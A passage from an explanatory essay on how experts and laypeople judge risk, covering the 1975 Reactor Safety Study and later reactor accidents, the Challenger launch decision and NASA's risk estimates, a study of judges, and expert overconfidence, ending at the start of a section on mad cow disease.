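| Incentive | The gap is largest for hazards that affect the employer, and people's views change when they move to an employer with different interests | Surveys before and after job changes, covering some hazards in which the employer has no stake |
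| Familiarity | Perceived risk falls with years of uneventful contact, whoever the employer is | Comparisons of new and long-serving plant workers and government inspectors |

The best evidence for self-selection comes from Swedish high school students aged 18 or 19, whom Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg and Sjöberg studied in 1991. Students in science and technology programs were much less worried about nuclear risks than those studying social science or the humanities, a larger difference than that between boys and girls. The students were not yet experts and no nuclear company was paying them, but those in science programs had taken some science courses, so knowledge could explain part of the difference. The study also concerns choice of field, not employer, so it can't show whether the more worried science students would later choose universities over nuclear companies.

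Knowledge is a weaker explanation for differences in perceived risk. Sjöberg reported that people who knew more about a hazard usually saw less risk in it, but the correlation was only about 0.2, so knowledge accounted for about 4 percent of the variation. This figure comes from the general public, and a few basic questions may miss the specialized knowledge that separates one expert from another. A physicist at a national laboratory may know a great deal about waste containers that a university physicist does not.

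The evidence that incentives shape experts' judgments of risk is mostly circumstantial. Federal scientists saw less risk in nuclear waste than state employees did, and industry toxicologists were the most skeptical of animal tests that suggest a chemical causes cancer. In both cases the opinion suits the employer, but employers also have good reason to hire people who already share their views. Members of the Union of Concerned Scientists chose to join an organization with well-known positions on nuclear issues, so self-selection probably explains part of their disagreement with laboratory scientists too.

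Familiarity is the hardest to separate from the others. Older scientists in Colorado and New Mexico saw less risk in nuclear waste, as expected if familiarity reduces perceived risk, but so did older members of the public, few of whom could have worked with it. Experienced helicopter pilots rated some rare incidents as less risky than trainees did, perhaps because they were used to flying, but they had also read more accident reports. Testing the effect of familiarity would require experts who spend years around a hazard without getting better information about how often it causes harm.

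These explanations can all be true at once, so showing that one is true does not rule out the others. A student who is confident in nuclear technology may choose to study it, learn facts that justify some of that confidence, join a nuclear company and grow used to the work.

### Judges on law and on political questions

An experiment on judges provides better evidence that professional training can protect people from political bias. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave legal problems to 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. They also measured each person's worldview and asked about disputed political issues.

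In one problem, participants decided whether an officer had broken the law by alerting a family-counseling center. Some read that the center opposed abortion, and others that it was pro-choice. The center's position should have made no difference to their answers. But Kahan and colleagues found that among members of the public with egalitarian and individualist values, 52 percent saw a violation when the center was pro-choice and 60 percent when it opposed abortion.

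The judges' answers to the legal problems did not divide along cultural lines in this way. But Kahan and colleagues found that judges with different values disagreed about climate change and marijuana legalization, as members of the public did. If the judges had simply been less political than other people, they should have agreed more on climate change as well. They seem able to set their values aside when doing their own job but not when judging issues outside it.

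The study does not show that the judges interpreted the law correctly, since judges free of political bias could still have made the same legal mistake. The study could also have missed a small bias. If about 63 judges from each of two groups with opposing values had read each version of a problem, the gap between the groups would often have changed by more than 12 percentage points between versions by chance alone. An eight-point effect like the one in the abortion example would be hard to detect from that one problem.

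The experiment also does not separate the effects of legal training from those of self-selection or years on the bench. People who can apply a rule to a cause they dislike may be more likely to become judges. Judges also have an advantage over most nuclear waste scientists, because they practice the same kind of reasoning on many cases and must often explain their decisions in public. A physicist who calculates how radiation passes through a container may be in a position similar to that of the judges. But when the same physicist judges whether a government can keep waste safe for thousands of years, the question is much more like those on which the judges were as divided as everyone else.

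## Reactor accident estimates from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study to Fukushima

Surveys of nuclear scientists show which of them see little risk in nuclear technology, but not whether they are right. Reactor accidents offer a rough test. In 1975 a team of specialists published a probability for a meltdown, and the world's reactors have since accumulated thousands of reactor-years of operation. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.)

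The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its document number, estimated the probability of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years to produce it. Earlier estimates had relied on opinion. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 report which estimated that 3,400 people could die if a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and its emergency cooling and containment building also failed. After polling experts, the Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of this at around 1 in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

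Reactors of the type Rasmussen's team studied had run commercially for only about 200 reactor-years, without a meltdown, so the team had no meltdowns to count. They broke a meltdown into smaller failures, estimated how often each one happens, and combined the results.

### Event trees and fault trees

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If every cooling system fails, the water boils away and the fuel melts. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and splits at each safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence of events.

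A fault tree works backward from a system's failure to its possible causes. One of the study's examples is a loss of electricity to the safety equipment, which needs both alternating and direct current. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one is about 2 in 1,000. Alternating current can come from the grid or from the plant's diesel generators, so it fails only if both sources fail. If the grid failed 1 time in 50, the diesels failed 1 time in 20, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of losing alternating current would be 1 in 1,000.

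The table follows one accident from the study, in which a pressurized water reactor loses power from the grid. Auxiliary feedwater is a backup system that carries heat away from the reactor.

| Event | Probability | Frequency of the sequence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The grid fails | 0.2 per year | 1 in 5 years |
| Auxiliary feedwater also fails | 0.00015 | 1 in 33,000 years |
| Grid power does not return within about an hour, and the core melts | 0.2 | 1 in 170,000 years |
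| Power is still off when the containment's safety systems need it | 0.5 | 1 in 330,000 years |
| Pressure bursts the containment building | 0.6 | 1 in 560,000 years |

The probability that auxiliary feedwater fails depends on whether the grid is working. It is 0.00004 when the grid is working and almost four times as high when it is not, largely because two reactors at the site shared a diesel generator that could serve only one of them in a power cut. An analyst who overlooked this connection would have underestimated the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of almost four.

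The Reactor Safety Study combined the probabilities of all the accident sequences that end in a melted core and estimated a core damage frequency of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors expected in the United States by about 1980, this means one meltdown every 200 years on average.

The team had some evidence that the method worked for individual systems. For the two systems with enough operating records to compare, the predicted failure rates were within about a factor of two of the actual ones. The evidence for the overall meltdown rate was much weaker. Commercial and military reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident affecting the public, which the team took as a sign that the true rate was not much higher than their estimate. But the probability of 2,000 reactor-years without a meltdown is 90 percent if meltdowns happen once in 20,000 reactor-years,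 and still 67 percent if they happen once in 5,000.

The team had borrowed its methods from the Defense Department and NASA. In June 1975 NASA's administrator wrote to the Commission that NASA used similar trees but left out the numerical part because it had too little data on its own projects.

### The worst case and the summary

The team estimated deaths by combining possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data. They expected only about 1 in 170 meltdowns to kill more than ten people within a year or so. The worst accident they calculated would cause 3,300 early deaths and had a probability of about 1 in a billion per reactor-year. It would also cause about 1,500 cancer deaths a year from roughly 10 to 40 years after the accident, or 45,000 in total. *All About Meltdowns*, by the Canadian campaign group CCNR, gives the same total.

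Most readers saw only the executive summary, which compared reactors with other dangers. It put the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people at 1 in a million per year, about the same as for a meteorite. The comparison covers only early deaths because, as a footnote explains, the team had no figures for the delayed effects of non-nuclear accidents.

The summary's most striking charts left out later deaths from cancer, which made up nearly all the deaths the team expected. The main report's averages for 100 reactors imply about 0.003 early deaths per year of operation and about 2 later cancer deaths, roughly 700 times as many.

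### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the Commission appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including both past critics and past defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that they could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that it had understated its uncertainty, in general "greatly".

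The reviewers found some errors that overstated the risk and others that understated it. Rasmussen's team had sometimes used pessimistic assumptions borrowed from safety regulation, and had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident. But it had dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems at once. The reviewers also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

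In March 1975, a fire burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Rasmussen's team then estimated that such fires would cause core melts at about 20 percent of the rate from all other causes, and concluded that this was within their margin of error. *Severe Accident Risks*, the Commission's 1990 reanalysis, supported the doubts about fires. It included the boiling water reactor from the original study and found that fires there were about four times as likely to damage the core as failures starting inside the plant's own systems.

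Lewis and colleagues had no objection in principle to basing probability estimates on judgment, and noted that the final odds on racehorses match the results remarkably well over many races. But bettors see the results of thousands of races, while the study's team had never seen a meltdown at a commercial reactor. The reviewers considered the trees sound and wanted the Commission to use them more widely. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the trees could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone had established.

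The trees could be useful even if the total was unreliable. For example, the team found that if both valves in a pair failed, high-pressure water could burst a weaker pipe outside the containment building and release radioactivity directly into the air. They calculated that testing the valves every month would make this accident about 20 times less likely. An engineer could see that the valves needed testing without knowing whether the chance of a meltdown was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000. By 1978 the affected reactors had dealt with the problem.

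In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its support for the executive summary. The campaign group WISE International quotes the Commission as saying it no longer regarded the study's numerical estimate of overall risk as reliable.

Some analysts thought the reviewers had been too hard on the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report from the contractor Science Applications, argued that the study's results were most likely too high by a factor of 12 and could not be more than a factor of 4 too low. It agreed that the error ranges were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

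### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, about two months after the Commission's statement, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island stopped. A valve opened to relieve pressure in the reactor and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and very little radioactivity escaped.

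The study had identified the main elements of this accident. It estimated that in the pressurized water reactor it analyzed, leaks from holes half an inch to two inches wide would cause core melts about seven times as often as breaks wider than six inches. It also listed relief valves failing to close as a possible failure. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's findings about small leaks, human error and unplanned shutdowns.

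The accident therefore gives more support to the team's account of how reactors fail than to their estimate of how often they fail. It also suggests a limit to the team's method, which was to analyze one pressurized water reactor and one boiling water reactor and treat each as typical. The reactor at Three Mile Island came from a different manufacturer than the pressurized water reactor in the study.

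### Comparing the estimate with the record

By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At a rate of one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents is about 0.7. There had been at least three: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima in Japan in 2011, where three reactors melted.

If accidents happen independently at a constant average rate, and the expected number is *m*, the Poisson probability of exactly *k* accidents is *m*ᵏ*e*⁻ᵐ/*k*!. For *m* = 0.725, the probability is 48.4 percent for no accidents, 35.1 percent for one, 12.7 percent for two and 3.7 percent for three or more.

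| What is counted | Reactor-years by 2011 | Expected accidents | Actual accidents | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reactors, Fukushima as one accident | 14,500 | 0.73 | 3 | 3.7% |
| All reactors, Fukushima as three accidents | 14,500 | 0.73 | 5 | 0.09% |
| Water-cooled types in the study, Fukushima as one | roughly 10,500 | 0.53 | 2 | 10% |
| American reactors only | about 3,600 | 0.18 | 1 | 16% |

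The 0.09 percent figure is misleading because the formula assumes independent accidents, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. For a test of this kind, it is better to count Fukushima once. But the study's estimate was per reactor, so an estimate of the average rate should include all three melted cores. Counting all three gives five meltdowns in 14,500 reactor-years, or one per 2,900, while counting Fukushima once gives three, or one per 4,800. Both rates are very uncertain because there were only three independent accidents. With Fukushima counted once, a standard 95 percent interval runs from about one per 23,000 reactor-years to one per 1,700.

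The third row leaves out Chernobyl, whose graphite-moderated reactor was very different from any design the team had analyzed. The American figures are the fairest in one respect, since the study covered only American plants. But the team also warned against applying its results to more than 100 plants or beyond five to ten years. Even with 100 reactors running for ten years, the expected number of accidents would be only 0.05, and the chance of at least one would be 5 percent. One unlikely event is weak evidence that the estimate was wrong, though it does not support the estimate.

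Stopping the count just after an accident makes the record look worse. By the end of 2023 the world total was about 20,000 reactor-years, with no further meltdowns at power stations. The expected number of meltdowns is then 1, and the chance of three or more is 8 percent. But the count omits smaller accidents, such as the partial melting of fuel at France's Saint-Laurent plant in 1969 and 1980.

The team had also given its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five. At the high end, 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents by 2011 would be 3.6, so three would be unsurprising. The central estimate was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of about four, but the record falls within the team's published range, which the summary's comparisons had obscured. The record fits much less well with the claim that the estimate was 12 times too high. That claim implies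 one meltdown per 240,000 reactor-years, which would have made the chance of three or more by 2011 less than 1 in 20,000.

Later researchers have tried to improve on such simple counts. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque, in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi Core Meltdown Changed the Probability of Nuclear Accidents?* (2014), argued that the assumption of independent events does not hold. They used a model that gives recent years more weight and found that Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a meltdown in the following year tenfold. Such a model can respond to real changes in safety, but it also reacts strongly to a single accident, and its estimate would fall again after many years without one.

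Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette measured accidents by cost in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017). They estimated that accidents costing more than $20 million happen about 0.003 times per reactor-year, or slightly more than once a year worldwide. They also estimated an even chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. This second estimate excludes any safety improvements made after Fukushima and relies on very few extreme cases. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as all 173 other events in the comparison.

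### The tsunami at Fukushima

The earthquake of March 11, 2011, cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and its diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high reached the site. The operator, TEPCO, had prepared the plant for a wave of about 6 meters. The water flooded switchgear, batteries, and most of the generators. Over the next few days, the cores of three reactors melted.

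The Reactor Safety Study covered two types of water-cooled reactor, including the boiling water type used at Fukushima. For the boiling water reactor they analyzed, the team found that failure to remove heat after a shutdown was one of the most likely causes of a meltdown, and predicted that gas from the melting core would burst the relatively small containment. So they had a good idea of what would happen inside such a reactor, but they calculated the probability of an accident mainly from equipment failures within the plant.

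The Reactor Safety Study covers tidal waves in a few lines. Coastal plants had to withstand the largest waves that could be expected, so the team judged the remaining danger to be "negligible". This assumed that each plant's designers had estimated the largest wave correctly. In 2008 TEPCO's analysts calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at Fukushima, but by 2011 the company had not built defenses against one that high. Specialists had thought of the danger but wrongly left it out of the design and the risk estimate.

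Common causes of failure are especially damaging to this method because they make it invalid to multiply the probabilities. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, imagines two safety valves that each have a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in 250,000. But bad maintenance or extreme heat could disable both. If that happened once in 10,000 years, a double failure would be about 25 times as likely as calculated, even if the figure for each valve was accurate.

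A large tsunami has the same effect on the loss-of-power sequence. Suppose a wave high enough to destroy the grid connection and all the backup power reaches a plant once in 1,000 years. The probabilities of 0.00015 and 0.2 no longer apply, because the backups will fail and the power will not return within an hour. The plant would then have a tsunami-caused meltdown about once in 1,000 years, which is 20 times the study's estimate for all causes together. Leaving out an event because it seems too rare can therefore make the total estimate far too low.

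Adding up reactors one by one creates a similar problem. The team estimated the risk from 100 reactors by multiplying an average reactor's risk by 100, although the reactors were at only 68 sites. This gives the right average number of meltdowns if the risk per reactor is right, but it doesn't show how often several reactors at one site will melt down together.

Hansson argues that no method can identify every chain of events that might lead to a major accident, so analysts cannot determine the total risk of a complex technology by listing them. An incomplete total can still be useful. Rasmussen's was probably within a factor of ten of the truth, which is close enough for many decisions. But omitting a cause usually makes an estimate too low, since adding another way for a reactor to fail cannot make failure less likely. Pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the study may have offset some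 of this error, but nobody could have known in advance that they would offset enough.

### Deaths, land and money

Meltdowns have killed far fewer people than many feared. Three Mile Island caused no detectable deaths from radiation, and nobody at Fukushima died of acute radiation sickness. Chernobyl killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated that its radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people. Other estimates, which include small doses received across Europe, are in the tens of thousands.

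Over a quarter of the laypeople in the Oregon study expected 100,000 or more deaths in a disastrous year, and no reactor accident has come near that number. Estimates above 10,000 deaths are harder to dismiss, because the Reactor Safety Study's own worst case comes to about 48,000 deaths if later cancers are included. Three accidents also cannot rule out a disastrous year, which is what these people were imagining.

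More recent analysis supports the low early death tolls. In its *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* (2012), the Commission modeled severe accidents at the two plants Rasmussen's team had used. It found that radioactivity would escape more slowly and in smaller amounts than earlier studies had assumed, causing essentially no early deaths from radiation.

Early deaths are only part of the harm. Officials in Fukushima Prefecture have attributed more than 2,000 deaths to the hardships of evacuation and displacement, many of them among old or sick people. Rasmussen's team calculated seven kinds of harm, which did not include such deaths. In their model, evacuation was a financial cost and a way to reduce radiation exposure.

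The team also seems to have underestimated damage to land and property. The worst accident in its study would force people out of 290 square miles and cost $14 billion, or about $70 billion in 2016 prices. The evacuation zones around Fukushima still covered roughly 440 square miles in 2013. In December 2016 the Japanese economy ministry put the cost of compensation, decontamination and waste storage at 13.5 trillion yen, then about $115 billion. The comparison is imprecise because three reactors melted at Fukushima and Japan's cleanup standards differ from the study's. But the team had given its $14 billion accident a probability of 1 in a billion per reactor-year, and a costlier accident happened within 14,500 reactor-years.

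The experts were probably too optimistic about how often reactors melt down, while many laypeople were too pessimistic about how many people a meltdown kills. The first error lowers an estimate of expected deaths, and the second raises it. If experts estimate a quarter of the true frequency and the correct death toll, their estimate of expected deaths is a quarter of the true figure. If laypeople estimate the correct frequency but ten times the true death toll, theirs is ten times the true figure. The experts would then be closer on expected deaths, but the laypeople's estimate of accident frequency would be more useful for deciding where to build a reactor or how much insurance it needs.

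## The space shuttle and the gap between managers and engineers

Rasmussen's team published one central estimate of the chance of a meltdown, but people working on the space shuttle at NASA gave estimates of its danger that differed by a factor of a thousand.

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's 1986 report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management was right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and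 expect to lose only one.

Managers and engineers were less neatly divided over the shuttle's three liquid-fuel main engines. Management again gave a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000. Their estimate was closer to management's than to the Marshall engineers', as we would expect from an affiliation effect, though Rocketdyne's engineers may also have known more about which faults they had fixed.

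### How management arrived at 1 in 100,000

NASA's distrust of failure probabilities went back to the Apollo moon program. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), General Electric calculated that the chance of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely was less than 5 percent. NASA's administrator feared the number would do irreparable harm if it became public, so he ended the work. Apollo then succeeded in six of seven attempted landings, which gave NASA's engineers some reason to doubt such calculations.

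The agency later needed numerical risk estimates because it planned to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered Jupiter probe, from a shuttle, and a presidential directive required a safety review. A contractor, the J. H. Wiggins Company, found that between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 launches of other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically. The committee overseeing the work decided that the shuttle's boosters would be more reliable than these older rockets and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1983 analysts at Teledyne Energy Systems, working for the Air Force, complained that the committee had disregarded the data without any quantitative justification. They put the rate at around 1 in 100.

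In 1985 NASA's Johnson Space Center did its own analysis, which assigned a probability level to each kind of failure. A fracture in a booster's case or joints, which is close to what destroyed Challenger, was given level 2, defined in a separate table as 1 in 100,000. Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a House committee that 1 in 1,000 was probably a little pessimistic. He said the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000, which was also "our design objective". NASA had based its probabilities on engineering judgment, he said, because it lacked statistical data.

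An objective describes how safe a vehicle ought to be, so using it as an estimate assumes the designers have already met it. Feynman found the same confusion in a NASA document, which gave the probability of success as "necessarily very close to 1.0" because the shuttle carried people. He couldn't tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had based his estimate on earlier rocket flights. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Because the shuttle had two boosters, even a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each would mean a failure about once in 50 flights.

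NASA had also promoted the shuttle as comparable to an airliner, which would have been hard to reconcile with a risk of 1 in 100. Feynman suggested that managers might have exaggerated its safety to protect their funding, or might have sincerely believed their figure. NASA's accounts of the figure vary. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a later director of shuttle operations gave NASA's pre-Challenger estimate as 1 in 10,000.

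### O-ring damage as a margin of safety

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, says that neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. In 1977 a test showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, but Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause serious problems. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the rings. As more damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable.

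Before Challenger's last flight, officials noted that erosion on an earlier flight had reached only a third of the way to the center of an O-ring. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut three times as deep. The officials concluded that there was "a safety factor of three".

Feynman objected that this reversed the meaning of the term. Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to allow for unexpected loads and flaws in the material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because it was not supposed to crack at all. The damage also varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody fully understood, so a later flight could suffer worse damage than any seen so far. Officials had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice as high as it predicted.

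Earlier successes made the damage seem less alarming. But the shuttle had flown only 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight. The probability of that record is 79 percent if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, the engineers' estimate, and nearly 100 percent if it is 1 in 100,000, management's estimate. The record therefore gave almost no reason to prefer management's estimate to the engineers'. Even if the risk were 1 in 10, the probability of 24 successes in a row would be 8 percent.

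### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26 degrees Fahrenheit at launch. Thiokol's engineers feared that the O-rings would not seal in such cold. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, recounts that the engineers raised this concern with NASA in two teleconferences that evening. Thiokol at first recommended in writing against launching below 53 degrees.

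NASA officials testified that they rejected the recommendation because the engineers' data "didn't hold together", the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. They had some basis for this, since O-ring damage had also occurred in warm weather. The link with temperature becomes clear only after adding the flights without damage. All four flights with O-rings at 63 degrees or below had some damage, compared with three of about twenty warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been less than 1 percent.

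Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion. One of them told Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection, although its engineers still opposed the launch.

The senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about this dispute. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, testified that he had decided not to pass the matter up to the next level. The senior officials also did not know that damage to an O-ring in 1985 had led to a formal constraint on launches, or that Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had waived the constraint six times in a row. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

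In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that people at Marshall and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage while following ordinary engineering procedures, and that managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She called this process the normalization of deviance. Each time they found unexpected damage, they analyzed it, found reasons to think the joint would still hold, and classified it as an acceptable risk. That judgment became the starting point for the next decision. On the night before the launch, Marshall's managers demanded a quantitative argument, as they usually did, and the engineers could not produce one in time.

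The engineers' own history supports Vaughan, since engineers as well as managers accepted the damage. Roger Boisjoly, one of the strongest opponents of the launch, testified that test results had made him comfortable with continuing to fly under normal conditions, by which he meant conditions within the existing data. In the late 1970s, NASA's engineers had objected to the joint while Thiokol's had defended it.

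Normalization explains the treatment of the O-rings better than it explains the figure of 1 in 100,000. NASA's chief engineer gave it as a design objective, and people could believe it without years of exposure to damaged O-rings.

### Comparing the estimates with 135 flights

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of about one loss in 68 flights. If every flight has the same independent risk *p*, the probability of at least two losses is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹³⁵ − 135*p*(1 − *p*)¹³⁴. The table gives this probability for the main estimates of *p*, including one of about 1 in 35 by Robert Weatherwax, who co-wrote the Teledyne study.

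| Estimated risk per flight | Source | Expected losses | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management | 0.00135 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | Wiggins, lower figure | 0.0135 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Wiggins, higher figure | 0.135 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 35 | Weatherwax | 3.9 | 90% |

The engineers' estimate fits the overall record well, and management's is far off. But the risk changed over time. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used what NASA had learned in 30 years of flights to calculate the shuttle's risk at earlier dates. She found that the risk fell little over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after events such as the two accidents had revealed the dangers.

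*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives a retrospective risk estimate of 1 in 12 for the first flight. A newspaper report quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. By either estimate, the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 understated the risk of the early flights by a factor of about ten.

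The retrospective figures are also expert estimates, made by analysts who knew which parts had failed. If the risk of loss per flight was 1 in 9 and later 1 in 10, the expected number of losses in the first 25 flights was 2.6, and NASA had one. At those risks, the probability of one loss or none is about 25 percent, so the record doesn't confirm or contradict the estimates.

Benjamin and colleagues also calculated that a detailed analysis just before Challenger's last flight, without the lessons of the two accidents, would have put the risk at about a fifth of its actual level. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, the analysts would have estimated about 1 in 50, which is still 2,000 times management's figure. Problems that nobody had fully understood can therefore account for only a small part of management's error.

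The lessons of the first shuttle accident did not prevent the second. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck shuttles before a piece of it made a hole in Columbia's wing. Benjamin and colleagues point out that NASA knew before each accident that the part that failed could cause damage, but earlier successes had made people overconfident. Formal risk analysis did not correct this overconfidence. NASA estimated the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at 1 in 131 in 1995 and 1 in 234 in 1998. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, attribute much of the optimism to analysts' neglect of human mistakes. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, write that such analyses usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and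 early flights have exposed many of its faults.

### Ranges that are too narrow

NASA's managers had a budget and a launch schedule to protect, but technical experts can be overconfident without such pressures. For *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (1976), Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers, who specialize in soil and foundations, to predict how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range they thought had a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

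If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. Their errors were probably not independent, because all seven were judging the same clay and had presumably learned similar methods, so this one embankment is weaker evidence than seven separate ones would be.

Physics offers many more cases, because physicists publish measurements with a stated uncertainty, and later, more precise measurements show whether it was large enough. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. In 1929 Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,796 kilometers per second, plus or minus 4. In 1941 he recommended 299,776, again plus or minus 4, a range that does not overlap the first. The modern value is about 299,792, so the later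 recommendation was worse, and its error was four times the stated uncertainty. Even if Birge meant the range to have only a 50 percent chance of containing the true value, an error that large should happen less than 1 percent of the time.

Scientists can calculate the uncertainty caused by scatter in their measurements. But an unnoticed equipment fault may shift all the measurements in the same direction, so they agree closely and are all wrong. To state an honest range, scientists must also guess about such faults.

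Structured expert elicitation is meant to improve these guesses by controlling how researchers question experts and combine their answers. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", experts first give ranges for test questions whose answers the researchers already know. Suppose each expert gives ten ranges, each of which should have a 90 percent chance of containing the answer. An expert whose ranges contain nine of the answers gets more weight on the real question than one whose ranges contain four.

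Colson and Cooke examined 33 such studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They set the weights using some of the test questions and checked the results on the others. Weighting by performance scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that rewards both calibration and narrow ranges. Its calibration was worse than that of equal weighting, but its ranges were much narrower, which gave it the higher combined score.

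This is good evidence that weighting experts' answers makes the combined answer more informative, but not that it eliminates overconfidence. Much of the protection against overconfidence seems to come from consulting several experts and keeping their disagreement in the result. If one engineer expects an embankment to fail at 10 to 14 feet and another at 20 to 24 feet, giving both equal weight produces a much wider range than either gave.

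The method also depends on test questions that resemble the real one. NASA could have asked its managers how often earlier rockets had failed, and given little weight to the risk estimates of those who answered badly. But a manager could have known that about 1 in 24 had failed and still insisted that the shuttle was different, as the committee overseeing the Wiggins study did.

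## Mad cow disease and other official reassurances that failed

The senior NASA officials who approved Challenger's last launch never heard about the engineers' doubts. In Britain, scientists put their doubts about the safety of beef in writing, but ministers didn't mention them to the public.

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that government vets in Britain first identified in November 1986. The UK Parliament's *BSE and CJD Update* explains that the disease spread quickly because processors turned infected carcasses into meat and bone meal, which farmers then fed to other cattle. The government banned this feed in July 1988. By then people had been eating infected cattle for years, and nobody knew whether the disease could pass to humans.

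### What the Southwood working party concluded

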